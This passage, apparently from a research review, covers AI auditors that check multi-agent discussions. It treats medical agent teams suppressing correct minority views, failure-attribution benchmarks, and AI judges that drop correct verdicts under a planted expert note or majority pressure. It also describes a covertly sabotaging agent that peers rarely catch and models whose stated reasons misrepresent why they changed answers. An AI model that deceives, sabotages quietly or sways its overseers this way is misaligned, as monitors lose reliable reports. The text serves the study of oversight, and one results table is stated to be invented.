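| Unresolved conflict | An agent that ignores contradictory claims | 9.33% | 14 |
| Minority suppression | A correct minority view that loses to a wrong majority | 5.11% | 14 |
| Authority bias | Trust in an agent's title or style over the evidence | 28.76% | 13 |
| Contradiction neglect | Claimed agreement despite incompatible reasons | 5.48% | 17 |
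| Self-contradiction | A lead agent that reverses itself without a reason | 18.53% | 16 |

The clinicians upheld 152 of the 200 flags and found six failures among the 200 unflagged steps. The average kappa between the auditor and the clinicians' majority was 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.63 among the clinicians. The clinicians reached only 0.50 on minority suppression, although the two experts who labelled the earlier discussions had reached 0.88. The later sample may have been harder, since the auditor had flagged half of its steps.

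Minority suppression is the category closest to a dropped warning. The auditor flags it when the agents disagreed, the minority was right, and the lead agent chose the majority's wrong answer. In one VQA-RAD case, a radiology agent saw enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain), while the cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. The lead agent noted that imaging expertise was relevant but still chose "normal" because two of the three agents had.

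The researchers report two rates for how often this happened. The per-audit rate counts each check of a lead agent's summary or decision separately. The per-case rate counts each question once, however many of its checks raised a flag.

| Team design | Flagged checks | Per-audit rate | Flagged cases | Per-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColaCare | 194 of 4,950 | 3.92% | 113 of 2,395 | 4.72% |
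| HealthcareAgent | 106 of 2,395 | 4.43% | 106 of 2,395 | 4.43% |
| MAC | 116 of 2,652 | 4.37% | 105 of 2,395 | 4.38% |
| MDAgents | 33 of 488 | 6.76% | 33 of 476 | 6.93% |
| MedAgents | 279 of 5,116 | 5.45% | 157 of 2,395 | 6.56% |
| All five | 728 of 15,601 | 4.67% | 514 of 10,056 | 5.11% |

ReConcile is missing because its vote involves no written summary or decision to check. HealthcareAgent has one check per case, so its two rates are identical. ColaCare has at least two checks per case, and when its summary and final decision both reject the same correct view, the per-audit table counts that view twice. An operator can use the per-case rate to see how many transcripts need a reader, but this rate tends to rise with the length of the discussion because every extra check is another chance of a flag. The per-audit rate is better for comparing decision steps.

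The per-audit rate of minority suppression was 2.60% on MedQA, 3.03% on SLAKE and 3.31% on PubMedQA, but 6.25% on MedXpertQA, 6.30% on PathVQA and 6.41% on VQA-RAD. The rate also rose from under 4% in the first round to between 17% and 19% in the second and third. Part of this rise probably comes from selection, because several of the designs stop once the agents agree, which leaves mostly disputed cases for the later rounds.

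These rates depend on an imperfect auditor. If the sample of 20 flags, of which 14 were upheld, is typical, about 510 of the 728 flags are real, or 3.3% of all checks. Because the sample is so small, the true precision could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%.

Recall is far less certain. The clinicians found no suppressed minority view in the 20 unflagged steps they reviewed, so the published sensitivity (another name for recall) is 100%. But the full study had 14,873 unflagged checks. If the auditor had missed a suppressed view in 1% of them, there would be about 149 more real cases, and recall would be 77%. Even if the auditor had missed a suppressed view in 10% of them, a random sample of 20 would contain no misses about 12% of the time.

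The rates also don't measure how often a correct minority loses, because their denominators include discussions in which all the agents agreed. Hu's much higher figures cover only groups with a correct minority, which lost the vote in 71% to 100% of cases.

They also don't show how often an agent gives up its own view. If a lead agent overrides a minority that objects to the end, the minority's warning has not been dropped. In another VQA-RAD case, a lung specialist agent argued during the review that a patient's windpipe had shifted to the right, then agreed with the others in the next round that it was normal. The objection was wrong. The researchers checked this case only for whether the lead agent had contradicted itself, so they did not record the specialist's change of position. A procedure that tracks each concern from the agent that raised it would have recorded the change.

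HealthcareAgent most closely resembles the release review, because it includes reviewers that look for medical errors, emergencies and ethical problems before a lead agent writes the final answer. The auditor found a suppressed minority view in 10.67% of HealthcareAgent's cases with the small Qwen models and in 0.67% with Gemini 3 Flash. The gap may be partly due to the choice of auditor, which was also Gemini 3 Flash. The auditor's listed inputs include the question, any image and the discussion, but not the answer key. If the auditor made the same medical mistake as the majority, it would have judged the correct minority wrong and raised no flag.

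## How accurately AI models locate the step where a group went wrong

To show a person what happened in the release review, an auditor has to point to turn 6, where Agent 1 approved the release. Nobody has measured how well AI models find the turn where an agent dropped a warning. The most similar task with published scores is failure attribution, in which a model is used to identify the agent and the step that caused a failure from the transcript of the failed run.

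### What failure attribution looks for

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced the task in 2025 and defined its target, the decisive error. Let τ be a run, with *Z*(τ) = 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ′ be the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit. Step *t* is a decisive error if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest one is the answer.

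In the release review, the answer is probably turn 2, because the billing run would not have failed if Agent 2 had searched the billing code instead of citing the tests. A perfectly accurate model would name that turn and not turn 6. The task also uses only runs already known to have failed, and each has exactly one answer. Most release reviews end well, many contain no serious concern, and an agent can drop a correct warning long before anything breaks.

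### Three ways to read a log

The 2025 study's dataset, Who&When, contains labelled logs of 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer practical questions, such as when a particular train was due. About two thirds of the logs have at most ten steps and come from teams that a program assembled. The rest are longer, with up to 130 steps, and come from Magentic-One, a team of five specialised agents designed by people. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes on each, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

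The researchers had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or one step at a time until it found a mistake, or it repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake until one step was left. These are the results, in percent, when GPT-4o did not know the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Tokens per long log |
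|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 | 87,720 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 | None |

On short logs, all three methods located the step where the group went wrong less often than random guessing would have. When GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task, accuracy on these logs rose to 25.5% for step-by-step reading and 24.0% for halving.

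No single method achieved both of the study's headline accuracies. Whole-log reading averaged 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault, and step-by-step reading averaged 14.2% for identifying the step. Whole-log reading lets the model compare all the agents before choosing one. Step-by-step reading stops at the first apparent mistake, so a harmless early slip can end the search.

The researchers also combined the two methods, using the whole log to choose an agent and then checking only that agent's steps. The combined method raised step accuracy on long logs to 12.3%, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step reading (both averaged over runs with and without the correct answer). It used 149,177 tokens per log, almost nine times as many as one whole-log reading. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three original methods fell to nearly zero.

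### Miscounted steps and disputed labels

Some of these errors were only miscounts. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the whole-log test and found that GPT-4o named a nonexistent step in 13.8% of long logs and 20.6% of short ones. Numbering the steps raised its accuracy from 6.0% to 20.7% on long logs and from 15.3% to 40.5% on short ones. Adding a reminder of the annotators' guidelines, such as choosing the most serious mistake if several agents had made one, then raised accuracy to 23.6% on long logs but lowered it to 35.5% on short ones. The step numbers therefore account for most of the gain. GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task in all of these tests.

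The labels are also a problem. When Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the long logs, they considered the labelled step uncertain in 14, some of them for more than one reason:

- In nine logs, the group had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake.
- In five, it was unclear which agent was at fault. In one of these, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
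- In seven, the labelled step contained no clear error.

OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but 7% of the uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. A low score can therefore mean that the question has no single right answer. People could also disagree about which turn to blame in the release review, where Agent 1 dropped its warning after three peers replied without addressing it. An audit can avoid this dispute by recording all of those turns instead of choosing one.

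### Recent models on the same logs

The 2025 scores are now out of date. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave Who&When logs to five recent commercial models and asked them directly for the faulty step. Their results, in percent, were:

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
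|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

Judging from the percentages, there were only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. On the long logs, Opus 4.8 was right on only one more log than Opus 5, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5's step accuracy runs from about 21% to 54%.

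More elaborate methods do somewhat better. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first mapped which steps used information from earlier ones. It then listed suspicious steps, traced where each error came from and what happened to it in later steps, and chose the decisive error. In one log, a browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the decisive error.

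Deng and colleagues tested DeFA on all 184 logs with three models and compared it with seven other methods, including whole-log reading. This table shows how often each of these two methods named the exact step, or came within one or three steps of it, in percent:

| Model | Whole log: exact | Within 1 | Within 3 | DeFA: exact | Within 1 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 46.7 | 68.5 | 52.7 | 57.1 | 71.7 |
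| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.7 | 46.2 | 72.8 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.8 | 46.7 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 69.0 |

DeFA was about three times as likely to name the exact step, but much of its lead disappears when near misses count. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole-log reading came within three steps slightly more often than DeFA did. The accuracy of whole-log reading also rises from about 16% to 46% when an answer can be off by one step, which suggests that the models were still miscounting. Numbering the steps might therefore close part of the gap with almost no extra work.

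In a log of ten steps or fewer, it is easy to come within three steps of the faulty one, because that range can cover most of the log. On long logs alone, GPT-4o, when answering from the whole log in the 2025 study, came within three steps in only 30.2% of cases and within five in 43.1%.

Improving a method's failure attribution can also make it worse at finding dropped warnings. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports step accuracy 3.45 points above the previous best on long logs and 4.40 points above on short ones. Its method traces the failure backwards and separates the original error from steps that merely pass it on. A later wrong step counts as passing the error on unless it adds a new error, substantially changes the old one or makes a consequential decision. Agent 1's "Agreed, the tests pass"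 in turn 6 only repeats what Agent 2 had written, so the method might discard that turn unless it treated the approval as consequential.

Scores are much higher on a newer collection, Who&When Pro, but they are not comparable with scores on the older one. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each of the 12,326 failed runs in Who&When Pro was made by inserting one error into a successful run, and was kept only if the run then failed. This makes the labels more reliable, but a planted error may be easier to spot than one the agents made themselves. On 300 of these logs, DeFA named the exact step in 76% to 80% of cases, and even whole-log reading did so in 68% to 72%.

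*BLADE* (2026) used the same collection's debate logs, which are closer to a release review. For these logs, an answer was correct if it named any turn by the right agent in the right round. An audit of warnings could use the same rule, because a reviewer who reads the right agent's turns in the right round will probably see the warning being withdrawn.

### Information that small models do not report

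Zheng and colleagues also investigated why small models score badly. They tested seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using three kinds of prompt. The best score was 23.8% on short logs and 17.9% on long ones.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations at the end of each step and scores how likely that step is to be the faulty one. Depending on the model, the probe found the right step in 37% to 48% of short logs and 18% to 29% of long ones. They conclude that the models contain information about the error that does not appear in their answers. The comparison with prompted models is uneven because only the probe was trained on labelled Who&When logs. It may have learned patterns specific to the dataset, such as where in a log the labelled errors tend to fall.

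A second experiment tested grafting, a method that changes how a model produces its answer. Grafting finds attention heads (components that select which earlier text a model draws on) that focus on the faulty step, and uses that focus to steer the heads that most influence the answer. It had higher step accuracy than all three kinds of prompt for every model and both types of log, with best results of 38.1% on short logs and 28.6% on long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra still did better than the grafted models when asked directly. Grafting also requires access to the model's weights, so it would mainly help an operator who has to run a small auditor on its own computers.

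### Changing a step and running the group again

The labels in Who&When are judgements about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which the annotators could not check. Ma and colleagues tested such judgements. Their software, DoVer, splits a failed run into separate attempts and has a model suggest what went wrong in each. A model then rewrites the coordinating agent's plan or one of its instructions, and the group continues from that point. They run each edit three times.

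The published logs contained only messages, so the researchers collected new failures with saved checkpoints. On questions from the long Who&When logs, they tested 171 edits:

| Result | Edits | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 27 | At least two of the three runs succeeded |
| Partly confirmed | 8 | The agents usually followed the edit and got closer to the answer, but at most one run succeeded |
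| Refuted | 31 | The agents usually followed the edit but got little or no closer |
| Inconclusive | 105 | Anything else, often because the agents did not carry out the edit |

In one refuted case, the model had blamed a browsing agent for failing to find a file. The edit told the agent to open the file, and it did, but the group still failed. The diagnosis was wrong because the agent had already opened that file in the original run, but only the rerun showed this. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, which it had no tool to do.

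Reruns can test a diagnosis in a way that reading a transcript can't, but most reruns on these questions were inconclusive. Results were better on easier questions, where 22 of 63 edits were confirmed and 18 were inconclusive. Some runs may have succeeded by luck, or because the model that wrote the edits knew the correct answer and hinted at it.

For the release review, an auditor could replace Agent 1's approval with a message that repeats the warning and see whether the group postpones the release. This tests whether the withdrawal affected the group's decision, unlike the earlier replay, which tests whether the peers caused the withdrawal. If the group releases the software anyway, Agent 1 still dropped a correct warning, but keeping it would probably not have saved the billing run.

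### Asking the agents which of them was at fault

The agents in a failed run may remember things that an outside reader would miss. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked each agent to review its own part of the run, note anything suspicious about the others, and then vote privately on who or what was at fault. The agents vote for an agent or another component, such as a sensor, so the method does not locate the step where the run went wrong.

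Votes by copies of a model were more accurate than a single evaluator, a copy of the same model that read the whole log. This held in all nine combinations of model and test, although one of the differences could be chance. On 121 short Who&When logs, votes by copies of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified the right agent in 55.4% of cases, and the single evaluator did so in 30.6%. On a simulated trading firm of twelve agents, with one planted fault in each run, the figures were 85.3% and 53.9%.

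However, the scoring favoured the votes. The vote tally always named the correct number of faulty components, while the single evaluator could name none or too many and be marked wrong. That may help explain why the evaluator scored 30.6%, below the about 36% expected from random guessing among the agents.

Letting the agents read each other's reviews before voting made the results much worse on the trading firm. Accuracy fell by 49 points for two of the three models, to 36.3% for DeepSeek. The runs contained a harmless oddity, a data feed that reported company results from the future, and most reviews mentioned it. After reading them, many agents kept their own suspect but added the analyst who used that feed, so that analyst received as many votes as the real culprit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also let the agents question each other, which raised accuracy again for two models, but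 not to the level of the independent votes.

On the two tests with complete usage figures, independent reviews and votes used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the single evaluator. The method can also miss a faulty agent that appears to be doing its job. One planted fault was a researcher agent that was supposed to argue for an investment but quietly undermined the case. When the agents read each other's reviews and questioned each other, they identified this agent in only 3 of 51 runs. This matters for dropped warnings because a reviewer that gives up its objection and approves a release also appears to be doing its job.

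### What a named step is worth to a reviewer

Suppose an AI auditor names one turn in each of 100 transcripts for a reviewer to check, and every transcript has 300 turns and contains a dropped warning. If the auditor were as accurate as Opus 5 on the long Who&When logs, it would name the right turn in about 36 transcripts. In the other 64, the reviewer would check a turn that might look ordinary and could close the case by mistake. This estimate is optimistic, because accuracy falls as logs get longer and no Who&When log has more than 130 steps.

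Reading a few turns on either side of the step a model names would catch some near misses, but the model is looking for the decisive error, while the auditor is looking for the point where a warning was dropped. In the release review, the decisive error is at turn 2 and Agent 1 withdraws its warning at turn 6. Even if the model correctly named turn 2, a reviewer who read three turns on either side would stop at turn 5 and miss the withdrawal.

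Models name the responsible agent more reliably than the step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs. In a 300-turn transcript where five agents spoke equally often, a reviewer could read the named agent's 60 turns instead of relying on a single turn. That is still a lot of reading, and the agent responsible for the failure may not be the one that dropped the warning.

Attribution also doesn't identify which transcripts an operator should open. Suppose 20 of 1,000 release reviews contain a dropped warning. An attribution tool would name a turn in all 1,000, and at 36% accuracy on those 20, about seven of the named turns would be useful.

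Starting from the concern, as the six-step procedure does, makes more sense because the search for the withdrawal then covers only Agent 1's later messages. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o found the faulty step more often when it checked only one agent's steps, which gives some support to this approach. Failure attribution would then be used only to help explain failures where nobody in the transcript raised a concern.

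## Whether AI auditors yield to the majority they are auditing

An auditor that finds the turn where Agent 1 withdrew its warning still has to judge whether the warning was correct. In the release review, one claim about billing was met with three replies that the tests pass. The auditor is a language model like the agents it reads, so the same replies could sway it too. AI analysts investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose messages they read.

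An auditor could also follow a hint in its own instructions about the expected verdict. Having several auditors vote does little to correct either error if they all make the same mistakes.

### High marks for reasoning with a wrong conclusion

In *The Formalism Trap*, Shehata and Li (2026) argue that AI judges give high marks to reasoning that looks rigorous and echoes a consensus, even if its conclusion is false. They analysed 22,500 answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each scored by a judge from a different model family. If they are right, an auditor might accept "the tests pass" because several agents repeated it in the style of a proper review.

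The experiment contained no discussion between agents, though. It follows the method of an earlier study by the same researchers, *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026). A model received system logs and had to link three facts in them to find a reference number. The prompt also suggested a wrong number. In most versions, the model was also told that one to five named AI reviewers would check its answer. If there were at least two reviewers, it was told that they had all agreed on the wrong number.

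The judge was not told how many reviewers the prompt had mentioned, or which ones. It could learn about the majority only if the answering model brought it up, so the study doesn't test whether a judge sides with a majority it reads about directly.

It is also doubtful that the judges made the mistakes the study attributes to them. Shehata and Li measure these with an index,

*D* = (*E* − 1) / 4 − *A*,

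where *E* is the judge's score for evidence, from 1 to 5, and *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call a judge "captured" when *D* is above 0.5. This can happen only when the answer is wrong and the evidence score is 4 or 5.

The paper defines *A* as the judge's own verdict, which would mean that a captured judge had contradicted itself, but later lists *A* among the measures a program calculates. According to the earlier study, a program checks whether the response contains the correct number, and the response loses credit if the judge finds that its final answer is a wrong number. The evidence score depends on how many of the three facts the reasoning cites.

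If a model cites all three facts but gives the reviewers' wrong number, the judge awards 5 for evidence and records that the model adopted the wrong number. The judge has followed its instructions, but the index counts it as captured.

In the earlier study, Shehata and Li treat almost the same gap as a sign that the answering model gave in. In one test with two reviewers, GPT-5.4 averaged 3.40 out of 5 for evidence but answered only 23% of the questions correctly. The judges recorded that it had adopted the wrong number in 74% of trials, so they evidently noticed most of the failures.

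*The Formalism Trap* also reports that a classifier predicted capture from labels such as "social conformity", with an AUROC of 0.88. But Gemini 3 Flash was given each complete record when it wrote the labels, including the judge's scores and whether the answer was correct. One of the labels was "evaluator capture". The classifier may therefore have been using descriptions of the outcome it was supposed to predict.

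The classifier would also be of limited use to an operator. At its default setting, its precision was 29% and its recall 71%. A stricter setting raised precision to 91%, but the classifier then found only about ten of the 396 captured cases in the test.

### What happens when a model reads about a consensus

We can learn more about auditors from the answering models in these experiments than from the judges, because each answering model, like an auditor, could read the evidence and also read that others had agreed on a conclusion the evidence contradicted. The earlier study reports the percentage of cases in which they still gave the correct number. The tests used background text from collections of general research questions (GAIA), software problems (SWE-bench) and long conversations (Multi-Challenge).

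| Model and background text | No reviewers | One reviewer, no stated opinion | Two reviewers agree on the wrong number | Five reviewers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
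| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini became much less accurate when the prompt stated that two reviewers had agreed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy hardly changed. The suggested wrong number alone does not explain the drop, because it appeared in every version of the prompt, including the one without reviewers. Mentioning a reviewer without an opinion made little difference, with one exception.

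An auditor of the release review would face a weaker form of this pressure. According to the prompt, the reviewers would evaluate the models' answers, but the agents in a stored transcript will never see the auditor's report. The simulated reviewers were also unanimous, whereas a transcript with a dropped warning contains at least one objection.

### Hints about the expected verdict

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a claimed expert opinion would sway AI judges that could check the evidence themselves. The judges could run code, query databases and open files to determine whether an agent had completed its task. Each judge assessed the same run three times, and the researchers took its majority verdict. They then added a note to the judge's instructions claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite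 verdict, and repeated the three assessments.

The note contained no evidence, but it reversed up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. It affected all four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b) on all five sets of tasks. In one example, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, then failed the run anyway. The run scored 0.99 without the note and 0.70 with it. A much weaker note, whose writer admitted they had only skimmed the run, still reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

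The judges often had the right evidence when they changed their verdicts. Brown and colleagues asked a panel of three models to compare each judge's work with and without the note. The panel concluded that in 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated properly and found the right answer, then overruled itself. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. One of the panel models, Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges being tested.

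The Claude judges also reversed more correct verdicts in the runs they investigated for longer. The longer investigation may not have made them easier to sway, since difficult cases could both take longer and leave a judge less certain.

The note's wording and position both mattered. In a test with Sonnet 4.6, a note had more effect when it stated that something was wrong than when it asked for a check, when it said "definitely" rather than "might", and when it cited an expert rather than an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as filler text of the same length.

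The note had about half as much effect in the middle of the run's transcript as it had in the judge's instructions. The three replies in the release review would be in the transcript, where the effect is weaker. A summary such as "Approved, 5 of 5" at the top of the auditor's prompt would be in the stronger position, so an operator should leave it out.

On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were easier to push into condemning good work than into approving bad work. Hu and Qu found a similar asymmetry when simulated peers pushed models to call texts "safe" or "unsafe". This might reassure an operator whose auditors read mostly approvals, but pushes to approve worked better on the fifth set, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs. Brown and colleagues suggest that the agents' passing tests may have given the judges a reason to approve. The release review contains the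 same kind of evidence, so an auditor there may be easier to push towards approval.

### Pressure from a boss, a colleague or a client

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) varied who applied the pressure and kept the evidence fixed. Language models played a senior associate at an accounting firm who had to estimate a figure in a manufacturer's accounts. In one case, the manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 to $2.0 million. After the model gave its estimate, someone told it, without giving a reason, that the estimate was too high or too low and asked it to reconsider.

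Wang tested eight recent models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of twelve configurations. The engagement partner, who supervises the work, changed the average estimate in nine of them. A colleague of equal rank did so in seven, but only three of these results remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. The client's chief financial officer had an effect in only a few. When the officer pushed for a figure closer to the company's own, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates.

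The models varied widely in how far a colleague's objection moved their estimates. Wang measured movement as a share of the gap between the company's figure and the team's expectation. Compared with a neutral request to confirm the estimate, an objection moved Google's Gemma 4 by 32 percentage points with reasoning on, and GPT-6 Luna by 3.5. GPT-6 Astra never changed its estimate when a colleague objected. The cases have no correct answer, so these figures show only how far the estimates moved. Each model faced a single challenger, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to a majority.

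A reviewer from another firm, with no stake in the result, changed the average in seven settings, so the models seem to have been warier of people with something to gain than of outsiders in general. An operator could try telling the auditor that the agents in the transcript had a goal, such as getting the release out that night. But Wang's models were answering a direct request, and an auditor reading a finished discussion may respond differently.

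The models' explanations were again an unreliable account of why they had changed their estimates. They usually cited the case documents as the reason, and only a minority mentioned the challenger.

### How nine judges can provide two effective votes

If one auditor is unreliable, an operator might ask nine and take a majority vote. The benefit depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose *n* votes have the same variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

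σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

An average of *m* independent votes would have a variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With nine votes and a correlation of 0.44, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99, or about two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Here ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, not their votes. Kohli scored each judge 1 if wrong and 0 if right on each question, then averaged the correlations across all 36 pairs of judges.

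Three of the question sets were about short texts. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the likelier explanation of an event. Each of these questions had answers from 100 people, and the most common answer counted as correct. In RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two AI responses. Kohli used 1,000 questions from each set.

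| Question set | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel did clearly worse than its best member on three of the four sets and about the same on MNLI, but an operator would need an answer key to find out which judge was best. Adding more judges would not help much, because at the MNLI correlation an unlimited number would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes. More elaborate ways of combining the votes also brought little improvement.

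All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges had made errors independently, unanimous wrong answers would almost never have occurred.

Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since the people also often disagreed. But on the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of them agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. The larger uncertainty is whether these results apply to audits, because Kohli tested short questions with fixed answers. The correlation could be higher or lower when judges read long transcripts.

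### When one message sways every auditor

Effective votes measure how much averaging reduces independent variation. They don't measure whether the judges are biased in the same direction, and a shared bias can make a panel fail even if the judges' remaining errors are independent.

This happened when Hu and Qu combined the verdicts of their six open-weight models into a panel, which marked a text as unsafe if at least four of them did. As well as peers who gave the wrong verdict, the experiment included peers who abstained. The table shows how often harmless texts were marked unsafe:

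| Condition | Average model | Panel | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models judge alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Peers say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

When the models judged alone, correlated errors accounted for the 13-point difference between the panel's actual and predicted rates. When the peers said "unsafe", the result could be explained without correlation, because four of the models followed such messages almost every time and four votes were enough to mark a text as unsafe.

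The panel resisted pressure in the other direction much better. When the peers called harmful texts safe, the average model's miss rate rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. A vote can therefore protect an audit if most of the voting models resist the pressure. The result might have been different with six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, which readily followed the peers in both directions.

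Some models yielded more to a single senior figure than to the peers. When a message from a "senior authority" called a harmful text safe, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 75.8%. Two other models abandoned about a third, and the remaining two abandoned none. In a real transcript, a lead agent's approval might likewise sway an auditor more than three replies from ordinary peers.

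### A proposed test: swapping the majority

None of these experiments gave an auditor the same discussion twice with only the majority changed. Hu and Qu came closest, because their simulated peers sometimes gave the correct verdict and sometimes the wrong one. But their models judged short texts, not a discussion in which both sides had given reasons. An operator could test its own auditor more directly. The following procedure is a proposal, and its results are invented:

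1. Collect 200 concerns that a person has already checked, half of them correct and half mistaken.
2. Write two versions of the discussion about each one. In both, Agent 1 states the concern with its reason, and Agent 2 replies that the tests pass. In one version, Agents 3, 4 and 5 agree with Agent 1. In the other, they agree with Agent 2. They add no facts in either version.
3. End both transcripts before Agent 1 speaks again, so that a withdrawal in only one of them can't affect the result.
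4. In separate calls, give the auditor each version together with the same code and documents, and ask whether the concern is correct.
5. Count the concerns for which the auditor gives different verdicts. Record whether each difference follows the majority or goes against it.

| | Verdict follows the majority | Verdict goes against the majority | Same verdict in both versions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
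| Correct concerns | 21 | 3 | 76 | 100 |
| Mistaken concerns | 17 | 3 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 38 | 6 | 156 | 200 |

If the majority had no effect, ordinary instability should produce about equal numbers of changes in each direction. The net effect of swapping the majority is therefore (38 − 6) / 200 = 16%. A split as uneven as 38 to 6 would occur by chance far less than once in 1,000 tests.

The same results can show how many real warnings an audit would miss. Suppose the auditor recognises 88 of 100 correct concerns when the majority supports them. When the majority opposes them, it misses 21 of those 88 but recognises 3 others, for a total of 70. The figure of 70 is more relevant to dropped warnings, because agents usually drop a warning when the others disagree. An operator that tested its auditor only on a mixture of both kinds of discussion would overestimate how many dropped warnings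 it could find.

A change of verdict isn't always a mistake. If Agents 3, 4 and 5 had each searched the billing code, their agreement would be evidence, and an auditor that could not read the code should consider it. But in this test the agents report no checks of their own, and the auditor can read the code.

### Warning the auditor

The cheapest remedy is an instruction not to trust earlier verdicts. Brown and colleagues tested this and three other remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured how often their note reversed a correct verdict (a harmful change) and how often it corrected a wrong one (a helpful change):

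| Remedy | Harmful changes, before → after | Helpful changes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
| Longer guidance based on the judge's past runs | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
| Second check of "fail" verdicts | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

The one-line warning prevented the most harmful changes, but it also prevented more than half of the helpful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the judge is right without a note. If this share is *p*, the warning saves 13% of the correct verdicts and loses 18% of the possible corrections. It therefore improves accuracy when

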